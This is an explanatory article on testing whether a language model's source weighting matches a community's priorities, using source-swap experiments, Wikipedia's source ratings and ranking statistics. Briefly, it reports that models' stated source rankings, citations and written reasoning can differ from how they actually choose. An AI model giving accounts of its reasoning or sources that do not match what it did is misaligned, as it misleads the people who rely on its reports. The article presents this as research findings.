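# Measuring whether a model's learned source weighting matches a community's stated priorities

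## What does it mean for a language model to weight its sources?

Source weighting is how much a claim's origin influences a language model's answers. Suppose a network of relief workers trains a model to answer questions about a flooded district. The network's stated priority is that reports from its own field staff should outweigh press coverage on local conditions. A coordinator asks how many families are sheltering in a certain school, and the model answers about 400, citing a field report.

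This apparent success does not establish that the model gave the field report more weight because of its source. The coordinator would see the same answer if the press had printed the same figure and the model had taken it from there, or if the search software had returned only field reports, leaving no press coverage to outweigh. The model may also have learned from hundreds of training examples that answers for this network end with a reference to a field report, and it may add one wherever the figure came from. To find out whether the report's origin decided the answer, the coordinator has to change the inputs. She could give the model a field report with the figure 400 and a newspaper article with the figure 250, then swap the two labels and ask again. If the answer is 400 both times, the source labels did not affect it.

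### How a community gets a model of its own

A language model gains most of its abilities in a long first round of training on a huge body of text. This training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit the text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set, such as a few thousand questions with answers that the network's staff wrote.

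In preference training, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters cannot see how the model arrived at an answer, so an answer may win because it cites a field report, even if the figure came from a different text.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. Developers use retrieval because models that rely on their parameters alone often make things up, as *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) explains. The retrieved passages may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and source weighting matters most when one occurs.

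Training after pretraining can change how a model weights its sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compares two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. One was given ordinary instruction tuning and the other was trained on a different model's written reasoning, and their source preferences differed markedly. This is encouraging for a community that wants to train its own priorities into a model, but it also means that the community can shift the weighting unintentionally.

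### Source weight as cause and effect

The source weight of a field report is the change in the model's answer when only the named source changes and the question, claim, wording and position in the prompt stay the same. The idea predates language models. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles on four disputed topics and varied the author or periodical named at the end. On the question of whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, some students read an article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, while others read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy.

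Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% when it carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. Scores on a quiz about the facts in the articles were similar (84.0% and 81.5% correct), so the students had learned the same content but accepted it to different degrees. Similarly, a model may repeat a report's contents at length but draw its conclusion from elsewhere.

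Schuster and colleagues carried the design over to models. They show a model two tables that disagree about one fact concerning an invented person or place, and they read off the probability that the model assigns to answer A, first with no labels and then with a source label on each table:

source preference = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

If the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the preference for A's source over B's is 0.20. Subtracting the first probability from the second removes any leaning the model had towards A for other reasons. Each pair appears in both orders because models tend to favour a particular position in the list.

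It is easy to mistake other influences for source weight, as Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, show. They added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, and then replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which a shift of 1 takes an answer from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. In three small open models the shift was close to a sum of two terms:

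shift = strength of the source + susceptibility of this question and this answer

The professor had the largest effect, while the friend and the dog were nearly level. Questions on which the friend's hint moved the answer a long way were mostly the ones on which the dog's did too (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). We can therefore learn little about a source just from an answer moving towards its claim, since some of the movement comes from the mention of an answer and some depends on the question. The source's own effect is the difference between professor and dog on the same questions. Hovland and Weiss had noted a similar limit in their own study, where they could measure only the gap between trusted and distrusted names. Without a neutral baseline, they could not tell how much the trusted name had added and how much the distrusted one had taken away.

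*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) adapts an index for numerical answers from research on how people take advice. The index divides the distance between the model's estimate and the average of the other sources by the distance between the source of interest and that average. Zero means the model's estimate matches the average of the others, and one means it matches the source of interest. In one of the paper's workplace scenarios, the other sources put customer retention near 82%, a dissenting analyst put it at 49%, and the model settled on 52 to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91. The model relied heavily on the analyst's message, but the index alone does not measure the weight it gave the analyst as a source, because in these experiments a plausible description of method, with statistics attached, was enough to turn the dissenter from the least influential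 source in the thread into the dominant one. Measuring the source weight would require attributing the same message to a different source.

The weight a model gives a source also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues had models choose between research papers with matched content that were attributed to different publication venues. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health and 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. A community's priorities usually depend on the subject too. The relief workers may want field reports to come first for shelter numbers but have no such preference for the weather forecast.

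### Retrieved, used, cited and professed sources

People use the phrase "the model's sources" to mean four different things. Retrieved sources are the texts that the search step puts in the prompt. Used sources are those without which the answer would have been different. Cited sources are those named in the answer. Professed sources are those the model lists when someone asks which sources it trusts.

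All four can differ in the relief workers' case. The search could return three press articles and one field report, and the model could take its figure from the press but cite the field report. When asked, the same model could rank field reports first. Of the four, the coordinator sees only the citation. Researchers use the term citation faithfulness for whether a citation names the text that produced the claim, and this needs separate tests.

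A model can also use a text without giving any weight to its source. For example, a model that copies its figure from whichever text comes first will use the field report when it comes first, but it would copy the same figure if the report were attributed to a different source.

The gap between stated source preferences and behaviour is the best documented of these. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour when two texts conflicted. In 139 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the significant preference reversed. Khan and colleagues also found a reversal in GPT-4.1-Mini, which seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly but leaned towards those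 with more when choosing between stories.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave each model a single relevant document from an untrustworthy source, such as fan fiction or an anonymous rant, and told it to ignore such material and to decline to answer when unsure. Every model they tested repeated the bad information more than 35% of the time, although all of them could correctly identify which kinds of source are better. The models date from 2025 or before, and those that reason at length before answering did better, so the gap between stated rankings and behaviour has probably changed in size since. Even so, a model's stated ranking seems inadequate as evidence of its weighting unless a community checks it against the model's behaviour.

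A model's written reasoning is also part of what it professes about its sources. In the customer-retention case, the model remarked before giving its estimate that the analyst's confidence interval was suspiciously narrow. The interval spanned 0.06 percentage points, which is impossible for a study of that size. The model still stayed close to the analyst's number, so someone who read only its criticism would have predicted a different answer.

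Retrieval happens before weighting and can make it irrelevant. If a search over thousands of press articles and forty field reports never returns a field report, the model has no field reports to weigh against the articles. If people then complain that the model ignores field staff, the problem may be the search index, which further training of the model won't fix.

### Weighting in the prompt and in the parameters

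So far the sources have been named texts in the prompt, which are easier to test because an experimenter can change the name and ask again. A model can also answer without any sources in the prompt. If the relief network fine-tuned it on two years of field reports, those reports changed its parameters, and its answer about the school may come from them without any source being named. A press archive in the earlier training may also have affected the parameters. The field reports can still outweigh the press, in the sense that the answer follows what the reports contained, but the coordinator's question includes no source label to change. An experimenter would instead have to change the source labels in the training data and train the model again, which takes far more computation.

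Training on a community's texts can therefore teach a model to repeat what the field reports said. It can also teach the model to favour a new field report over a new press article on a subject that neither kind of source had covered before. The first does not imply the second, because a model could memorise the old reports and still give a new one no more weight than any other text. For this reason, Schuster and colleagues invented both their facts and their sources, so that nothing the models remembered about either could determine the outcome.

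People, too, can remember a claim without associating it with its source. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. The net changes since before the reading were now roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, so the earlier gap had closed. Hovland and Weiss attributed this to students retaining the content but no longer spontaneously connecting it with the source that had made them doubt it. This does not explain how training works in a model, but it illustrates why a claim's influence and the memory of its origin need to be measured separately.

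Models learn their preference for certain names in training, but it is unclear how. Khan and colleagues counted how often the names of news outlets appear together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

### Agreement with a community and accuracy

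Most research on source weighting asks whether models favour sources that are actually reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking a model a question with a numerical answer, telling it that a news site gave a different number, and recording how far it revises its answer. The paper correlates the size of the revision with a reliability score for the site, which combines several existing rating schemes. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the models performed near chance. A site's popularity affected revisions about twice as much as its reliability did, but both effects were small.

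The same calculation measures agreement with the relief network if the network's own ranking replaces the reliability scores. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the field staff habitually count some families twice, a model that matches the network's priorities will repeat the error and still get an excellent agreement score. That score shows that the training worked, but judging whether the network ranks its sources correctly requires evidence about the flooded district.

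Training every model to prefer reputable institutions would not avoid this. Eleven of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested already favour government agencies and newspapers over private persons and social media accounts. That order is wrong for the relief workers, because their best source may be a named volunteer, and the model would treat the volunteer as a private person. Schuster and colleagues hold that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" to train towards, and that people whom institutions overlook are sometimes the more credible witnesses. A general preference for prestige can also be mistaken for the network's priorities in a test. If the field reports in the test carry a ministry's letterhead, a model that simply prefers prestigious sources will pass. To tell the two apart, the test needs cases in which prestige and the community's ranking favour different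 sources.

Models' existing source preferences do not always follow prestige or public opinion. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, presented six models with profound-sounding but empty statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Participants from 24 countries in the original study had found the scientist more credible (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format, and rated both about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favoured the scientist in ten of the twelve combinations. Because there were only two statements of each kind, the study shows that the reversal happens but not how widely. A community that gives spiritual teachers authority on some subjects would find that the untrained models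 agreed with it on one phrasing and disagreed on the next, for reasons unrelated to its priorities.

### What a source's credibility rests on

Research on human judgement treats credibility as something people perceive in a source, so it differs from one audience to another. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a 1999 article on why people believe computers, describes four types of credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that friends tell the truth and car salesmen may not. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, for instance through a prize or a professional title. Surface credibility comes from a quick look at the source, and experienced credibility comes from dealing with it over time.

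Schuster and colleagues sort their tests of models by presumed and reputed credibility, two categories from Fogg and Tseng's 1999 framework. Preferring any government agency over any social media user falls under presumed credibility. Preferring a newspaper with a large circulation over one with a small circulation falls under reputed credibility, and all 13 models tended to have this preference.

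The distinction matters for the relief workers because their own ranking probably rests on having seen which offices count carefully. A model given a "field report" has only its general assumptions about field reports, unless training or the prompt supplies more. Telling a model that a source is reliable affects some models much more than others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested prompts that described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, when the source was pointing to a wrong option. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which the model Gemma adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while the rate for a GPT model rose from 7.4% to 9.6%. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved towards a source's answer even when told that the source had a record of zero accuracy.

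Guan also tested a visible track record, which comes closer to experience. The prompt contained a full log of two invented villagers' forecasts of a river's level over twenty weeks, in which one was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave a new river forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a scale of 100. Five of them also favored that villager's claims about hidden natural causes, such as the cause of a fever, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. For claims about spirits, the advantage was at most 5.8 points. Most of these models therefore applied a reputation earned on one subject to some other subjects but hardly at all to others. A community that wants a model to give credence to its field staff on both shelter numbers and who controls a road would have to state and test both priorities.

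## How can a community's priorities become a target that a model is scored against?

The relief network wants field reports to outweigh press coverage on local conditions. A new volunteer could work with that instruction, but it is too vague to score a model against. It does not specify how many newspapers it takes to outweigh one field report, whether a closed road forty kilometres away is a local condition, or what the model should do when two field reports disagree. Someone has to answer these questions before testing starts. The answers turn the community's stated priorities into a target, written as rankings, weights or rules that a model can match or fail to match.

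Communities state their priorities in many forms, and often they name no sources at all. Wikipedia's editors do name them, and in great detail.

### Wikipedia's perennial sources list

Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list of sources whose reliability they repeatedly debate, and they place each source in a category.

| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
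| Generally reliable | Independent, with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking | *The New York Times*, Al Jazeera, Amnesty International |
| No consensus, or additional considerations apply | Needs more thought before use | *China Daily*, *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Normally not for use, and never for facts about a living person | The Federalist, *Daily Kos*, Amazon user reviews |
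| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | *Daily Mail*, RT, *The Epoch Times* |
| Blacklisted | On the spam blacklist, usually after persistent abuse of links | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Editors settle these categories through public discussion. A source qualifies for Wikipedia's perennial sources list after two or more significant discussions, or after one request for comment, a formal procedure in which any editor can give a view. Under the list's instructions, deprecation always requires a request for comment addressed to the whole project. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but still treat it as generally reliable on other topics, including hate groups and extremism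 in the United States.

The categories affect what editors do. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, anyone who cites a deprecated source may get an automatic warning, and software may undo the edit if the person is not logged in. After editors deprecate or blacklist a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it in the English edition falls by more than two thirds.

The five categories run only roughly from best to worst, which makes the list harder to turn into a ranking. Editors usually blacklist a site because people abuse links to it, so a blacklisted business directory such as ZoomInfo is not necessarily less reliable than a deprecated tabloid. Some sites, including Breitbart News, are both blacklisted and deprecated.

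The middle category is also a mixture. Wikipedia's further classification of perennial sources explains that editors group these sources because they all need the same extra care before use. The reasons for that care differ. In Wikipedia's perennial sources list, as it stood in 2025, Salon is in this category because editors cannot agree on its reliability and consider it biased or opinionated. Science-Based Medicine is in the same category, but its summary describes it as generally reliable, with a credible editorial board, and gives its lack of peer review as the complication. A program that read only the category column would rate the two sources equally.

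Many ratings apply only to one subject or period. Editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when Red Ventures took it over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, after it began publishing AI-generated articles. They have no consensus on the two years in between. A faithful target would need three entries for CNET, and the test would have to give the model a date.

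Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, covers only sources that people have repeatedly disputed, so a source's absence from it cannot count as a low rating. The list carries a notice that it is not a policy and that "context matters tremendously." Editors also disagree about its purpose. On Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page (2024), one editor distinguished the summary of frequent disputes that the list was meant to be from an index where people and programs could look up any source. A scorer would use it as an index. Other editors complained that the list had grown too long and that some ratings rested on old discussions with few participants. Editors have since split the list into subpages, and it continues to grow. In early 2026 they ruled against Grokipedia, the AI-based encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk, and against the web archive archive.today,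 to which Wikipedia had about 695,000 links.

Other language editions of Wikipedia have their own source lists or none. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found lists in 12 editions in May 2023, and editors were actively maintaining only six of them. The English list covered 1,156 web domains, the Chinese 211, the Russian 60 and the Swedish 51. Only 15.0% of the domains on the Russian list and 17.5% of those on the Chinese list were also on the English one. English editors had blacklisted lenta.ru, an online newspaper that articles in the Russian edition cite often, and had deprecated the *Daily Mail*, which appeared in articles in 181 editions. Each edition's list is therefore a separate target, and a model that learned the English list perfectly could still score badly against the Russian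 one.

Baigutanova and colleagues mention that outside ratings could be used instead of the editors' list, since the services that rate news sites agree well with one another. That agreement does not show that the services measure what the editors want, and their ratings can match the list only loosely. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for political leaning and factual reporting, grades each outlet as a whole, so its grade cannot match the three different verdicts that the editors' list gives CNET. Editors also ask a slightly different question, whether an encyclopedia should cite a source, and an accurate source may fail that test.

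Where a Wikipedia edition has no list, researchers can try to infer one from its editors' behaviour. D'Ignazi and Kaltenbrunner (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, model the reliability of sources from editing activity in several language editions. This approach could supply many of the missing lists. But the result describes how editors treat sources, and it becomes a statement of their priorities only if they review it and agree.

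### Communities that state values instead of sources

Communities that write down what they want from a model mostly produce general principles. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, ran an early attempt called Collective Constitutional AI with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A representative sample of Americans deliberated over principles for AI, and CIP and Anthropic fine-tuned a Claude model on the resulting "constitution".

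CIP's *Community Models* describes a version of this process that any group can use. Members propose principles on a website and vote on each other's. Software identifies opinion groups from the voting patterns, and a principle enters the constitution only if it has high support in every group. Suppose the relief network has 60 field staff who tend to vote one way and 40 office staff who tend to vote another. A principle supported by 95% of the field staff and 30% of the office staff has 69% support overall. It would pass under majority rule, but it fails here because too few office staff support it. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the finished constitution and revises it before the user sees anything, with no change to the model's parameters.

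CIP reports on three of the communities that went through the process. A group of Sri Lankan journalists asked for knowledge of local government and explanations with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted the model to recommend local, community-driven solutions before outside interventions. The third group, the Second Life Project, is made up of people returning to society after long prison terms. Its constitution always puts legal counsel ahead of contacting a parole officer.

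The parole rule is the closest of these to a ranking of sources, but it is about whom a person should turn to. It may not mean that the model should believe a lawyer over a parole officer about the date of a hearing. Anyone who wants to use it as a source priority would have to go back and ask the group whether they meant it that way.

CIP concludes that people often name abstract values before concrete needs, and it suggests starting instead from specific prompts that existing models get wrong. It also found that members made little use of the finished chatbots, so they had little chance to learn whether the principles captured what they wanted.

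*AI for Abolition?*, by Wang, Epps and colleagues, comes closer to a scoring scheme. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners of transformative and restorative justice, who bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, as an alternative to punishment. They turned six principles from this work into 12 criteria for a model's output. For example, "Violence creates more violence" became one criterion about suggesting non-violent actions and another about avoiding words such as "punishment" and "shame". They planned for annotators to choose between pairs of answers and rate each answer on every criterion, on a five-point scale, but had not yet run this evaluation when they published.

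None of the 12 criteria names a source. One rewards a model for recognising when existing channels, such as the criminal legal system, cause more harm. That doesn't establish that the practitioners want court records to count for less than participants' own accounts, so a scorer who included that preference in the target would be guessing.

Such a scheme can also end up with numerical weights that nobody chose. Four of the 12 criteria come from a single principle, "We can't spread what we don't practise", and two other principles have one criterion each. If someone added up the ratings, that principle would count four times as much as either of those two. Wang and colleagues plan to analyse adherence to each value as well as overall preference, which makes such an imbalance easier to notice.

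Some communities never write their preferences down. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, used Reddit votes instead. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but still received at least twice as many upvotes. They trained a model on more than a million of these pairs from 187 forums, with the forum's name in front of each question. Some of these forums care about sources. AskHistorians, for example, expects detailed academic answers with citations, while the History forum has no such rule. But upvotes don't show whether readers liked a comment for its sources, its tone or its politics, so upvotes alone cannot supply a target for source weighting.

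### Rankings, weights and rules

If a community can name its sources, the simplest target is a ranking. A group of hospital pharmacists, for example, might rank clinical guidelines first, then journal papers, case reports and news reports. People can often agree on an order when they could not agree on numbers. But a ranking doesn't show how much more one source should count than another, which matters when several sources contradict a higher-ranked one.

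A simple model of how evidence adds up makes this concrete. It uses the log-odds scale again, on which 0 is a probability of 50%:

log-odds of accepting a claim = b + (weights of the sources for it) − (weights of the sources against it)

Here b is the model's leaning before it sees any source. In this example, b is zero, a journal paper has a weight of 1.2, and a news report has a weight of 0.6. The table gives the model's probability of accepting a paper's claim as more news reports contradict it.

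| News reports against the paper | Log-odds | Probability of accepting the paper's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1.2 | 23% |

In this model, two news reports offset one paper. If the pharmacists want one paper to outweigh four reports, the model does not match their priorities, although it ranks the two kinds of source correctly. With a report's weight at 0.6, the paper would need a weight above 2.4. If they want one paper to outweigh any number of reports, no fixed weights can match that priority, because enough small weights always add up to more than a large one.

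If sources make mistakes independently of each other, the weights can be read as measures of reliability. On a yes-or-no claim, a source that is right with probability a should get a weight of log(a/(1 − a)), so a weight of 1.2 corresponds to a source that is right 77% of the time and 0.6 to one that is right 65% of the time. In a target, these percentages are the reliability the community attributes to each source, which may differ from the source's actual record. Sources that copy each other violate the independence assumption. If four newspapers reprint the same agency dispatch, a simple sum counts one source four times. A community that cares about this should state how copies count.

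Part of each weight comes simply from having a text that makes the claim, as with Guo and colleagues' professor and dog, and only the difference between the two weights depends on the source. Researchers can estimate weights from a model's choices between pairs of sources, for instance with the Bradley–Terry model.

Conditional rules can express priorities that vary by subject, which a single set of weights can't. The pharmacists may prefer guidelines to case reports for dosage, because a guideline draws on many patients. For a rare side effect, they may prefer case reports, because one could be the only record so far. A usable rule specifies the subject, the sources, which source takes priority and any exceptions. Wikipedia's editors make such an exception when they allow a deprecated newspaper as a source about itself. The model's score is the share of test cases in which its answer agrees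 with the source the rule ranks first.

Vague statements need rewriting before they fit any of these forms. "Respect local knowledge" might mean that a resident's account outweighs a ministry's figure, or only that the model should mention both. The most practical method is probably writing out specific conflicts and having members decide them. For example, the relief network's members could choose between yesterday's field report and a ministry bulletin from this morning. If nearly everyone picks the field report, the network has a rule about how much a day's delay matters. If members split evenly, the priority does not cover that case, and it should not count towards the model's score.

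Schuster and colleagues' objection that no hierarchy of sources holds in every context applies to all such targets. Wikipedia's own guideline on reliable sources supports the objection. It states that a source can be reliable for one fact and not for another, and that information an otherwise good source gives in passing, away from its main topic, may be unreliable. Any finite set of rules will therefore misjudge some cases. For example, if a field report puts 4,000 families in a school with twelve rooms, the number is probably a typing error, but a rule that puts field reports first would penalize a model for preferring the press figure.

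The objection seems decisive against a single ranking applied to everything, but it is much weaker against rules that members have checked on real cases. A target only has to be right about the cases it scores, and members can remove the twelve-room school or record their own verdict on it. The remaining problem is the number of test cases. Five sources make ten pairs, and judging each pair separately in ten subjects makes 100 comparisons. At 40 test cases per comparison, the community needs 4,000 cases. It will have to decide where context changes its judgement most and accept a rougher target elsewhere.

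### Whose priorities, and as of when?

A target also depends on who took part in making it. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger regards the perennial sources list as ideologically one-sided. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he argues that editors treat the list as strict policy, although it has no such official standing, and that Wikipedia should again permit citations from sources it now excludes. Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, told Reason for *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) that the idea of a takeover by activists "just doesn't really track". Evaluators can score a model against the list without settling this dispute, but they need to describe the score accurately, for example as agreement with the editors who joined the discussions, because readers and former editors may hold other views.

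People with a stake in the ratings may have no part in making them. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision on the Anti-Defamation League, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources. The relief network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its field staff have a reason to rank field reports first, while the families in the school know more about it than anyone but have no vote.

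Researchers sometimes use substitutes for a community's members, which adds more guesswork. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough members of each forum, so they hired people who resembled the members and asked them which of two answers would get more upvotes there. Of these annotators, 58% used the forum at least occasionally. Their agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences of taste within the forums, and some may come from the annotators' unfamiliarity with them, but the figure does not separate the two.

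When subgroups have different priorities, the community can keep a separate target for each group or, as in CIP's process, keep only the priorities that every group supports. The shared target is easier to defend, but it drops the contested priorities, which may be the reason the community wanted its own model. Averaging everyone's rankings avoids this choice but can produce a ranking that no member holds.

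A community's priorities also change, so a target needs a date. In 2010, Wikipedia's editors rated Fox News as politically biased but generally reliable. They withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for its politics and science reporting in July 2020, called that reporting marginally reliable in 2022, and rated it generally unreliable by June 2024. A model trained on the 2022 ratings and scored against the 2024 ones would be marked wrong on Fox News even if it had learned its training ratings perfectly. Scoring the model against both the version it was trained on and the current one separates failures of training from changes in the community's priorities.

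### Scoring a model against the target

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, based on how they order every pair of sources. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same source higher and discordant if they disagree.

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the community ranks five sources A, B, C, D, E, and the model's source weights give the order B, A, C, E, D. Five sources make ten pairs. The rankings disagree on two pairs, A and B and D and E, and agree on the other eight, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect match would give 1, a complete reversal would give −1, and random orders would average 0.

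Tau counts all disagreements equally, even when the community would not. The orders B, A, C, E, D and A, B, E, C, D both have two discordant pairs and score 0.6. If the community accepts A, B and C and forbids D and E, the first order never places a forbidden source above an accepted one, but the second places E above C. When a community forbids some sources, the scorer should separately report how often the model prefers a forbidden source to an accepted one. Pairs within a single category, such as two deprecated newspapers, have no right order, so the scorer should leave them out or use a variant of tau that allows for ties. Tau also ignores distances, so the model that lets two news reports offset one paper still gets full marks for that pair. Only test cases with one paper against four reports would expose the mismatch.

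Five sources are too few for a convincing result. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 score 0.6 or more, so a model that ranked the sources at random would do that well about 12% of the time. With ten sources, fewer than 1% of random orders reach 0.6.

Rules need enough test cases for the same reason. A model that follows the dosage rule in 34 of 40 cases scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 71% to 93%. With the same score over 400 cases, the interval narrows to between 81% and 88%. To get an interval for tau, a scorer can redraw the members and the test cases at random, with replacement, a thousand times, recompute tau each time and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Redrawing the members matters because a different sample of the community might have given a different ranking.

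Members of a community don't fully agree with each other, which sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how well any model can score. To estimate it, the scorer randomly splits the members into two halves, computes a ranking from each half and calculates tau between the two rankings, then averages the result over many splits. If the average is 0.7, a model that scores 0.6 against one half of the community matches that half nearly as well as the other half does. But 0.7 is somewhat too low as a ceiling, because a ranking from half the members is noisier than one from all of them. For ordinary correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for the smaller groups and would raise 0.7 to 0.82, but it is only a rough guide for tau.

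The ceiling can be high even when a community is divided. Suppose all 60 field staff rank field reports above ministry statistics and all 40 office staff rank them the other way round. In more than nine out of ten random splits, field staff have the majority in both halves, so both halves put field reports first. Split-half agreement on this pair is then very high, although 40 people disagree with the result. Scoring the model against each group separately shows the division. Kumar and colleagues could not run either check because Reddit releases only vote totals, so they had to assume that each forum's preferences were uniform.

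Even a score near the ceiling may owe little to the training. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested already lean towards established institutions, so a community with conventional tastes would find high agreement before it had trained anything. The scorer therefore needs a baseline, which is the score of the same model before the community's training, on the same cases. If that score is 0.4, the trained model's is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, then training has closed half of the gap:

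share of the gap closed = (trained − untrained) / (ceiling − untrained)

A raw accuracy score doesn't show how much a model has learned about a particular community. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two comments a forum had preferred. On political forums, it was right 64.2% of the time with the forum's name and 63.4% without it. Almost all of its success came from preferences that the forums shared or from clues in the question itself.

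They also gave their question-answering model the wrong forum's name. GPT-4, as judge, preferred these answers to those written with the right name in only 41% to 48% of comparisons, depending on the topic. Those rates are modestly below 50%, and GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators only 69.8% of the time, but the same kind of test suits source weighting well. The relief network can score its model against another organisation's ranking as well as its own. If the rankings differ but the scores are about equal, the model has probably not learned anything specific to the network. Training models on deliberately altered priorities would give stronger evidence.

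## Does the model choose differently when only the source label changes?

Comparing the relief network's model with the network's ranking first requires finding out how the model ranks the sources. A source swap does this by exchanging the labels on two texts without changing the texts. If the model's choice follows a label, that label has some weight in the choice.

### The steps of a source swap

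The coordinator starts with two short texts, A and B, about the same school. They should be about equally detailed, and either could have come from a field worker or a journalist. She removes anything that gives away the author, such as "our team visited" or the name of a newspaper, and labels each text with a source. Then, in four separate runs, she asks the model which text it would rely on.

| Run | First text | Second text |
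|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, labelled "field report" | B, labelled "press" |
| 2 | B, labelled "press" | A, labelled "field report" |
| 3 | A, labelled "press" | B, labelled "field report" |
| 4 | B, labelled "field report" | A, labelled "press" |

A model that always prefers text A picks the "field report" in runs 1 and 2, and a model that always picks the first text picks it in runs 1 and 4. Both score 50%, so a preference for better writing or for a position isn't mistaken for source weight. A model that always follows the "field report" label scores 100%. Most models will score somewhere in between, because everything else in the prompt can also affect their choices.

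Removing traces of the original source matters because a text that begins "our volunteers counted" under a press label gives the model two contradictory sources, and the model may follow the one in the text. This is hard to do by program because some names are also ordinary words. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced shop and website names with "the website", but their program had to match Target, Medium, Nature and Apple only when they were capitalised as names. The program then searched each text again, and the researchers excluded any that still contained a name.

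Khan and colleagues had a language model write 25 pairs of news stories, each pair on a single topic. For research papers, they took recent preprints and had ChatGPT paraphrase each title and abstract twice. They paired the two paraphrases with each other because models often prefer machine-written text, which would have put the original at a disadvantage. For products, they gave both shops the same description, since real shops sell identical goods.

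### Hiding a label and changing it

An experimenter can also remove the labels and compare the model's choices with and without them, as Schuster and colleagues did. This measures the labels' effect only in the pairings of source and content that really occur, and it provides the neutral baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked.

But comparing the model's choices with and without source labels can miss source weight entirely. Suppose the network's field reports are always more detailed than the press coverage, and the model picks them 95 times out of 100 whether or not it sees the labels. The model may still favor the network as a source, but the difference in detail could already be enough to decide its choices. Putting the press label on the detailed text would show whether the model still picks it.

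Hiding the source label also works when there is only one text and so no labels to swap. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has models evaluate a narrative text first without a source, then again after being told that a particular language model or a person of a stated nationality wrote it. The difference between the two evaluations is the effect of the attribution.

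### Outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues ran the most varied set of swaps so far, on 12 models from six providers. They used 60 news outlets read by Americans and balanced by political leaning, 50 publication venues, 70 online shops, and a second set of news outlets from the United States, Europe and China. In the direct test, the model saw only two names and ranked them. In the indirect test, it saw two texts with equivalent content under different names and chose one for a purpose, such as publishing a story or adding a paper to a seminar's reading list.

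Models showed much stronger preferences in the direct test. For publication venues, how often GPT-4.1-Mini chose each venue varied more when it ranked names (a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points) than when it chose between papers (13.7 points). How well the two rankings agreed varied widely between models and kinds of source.

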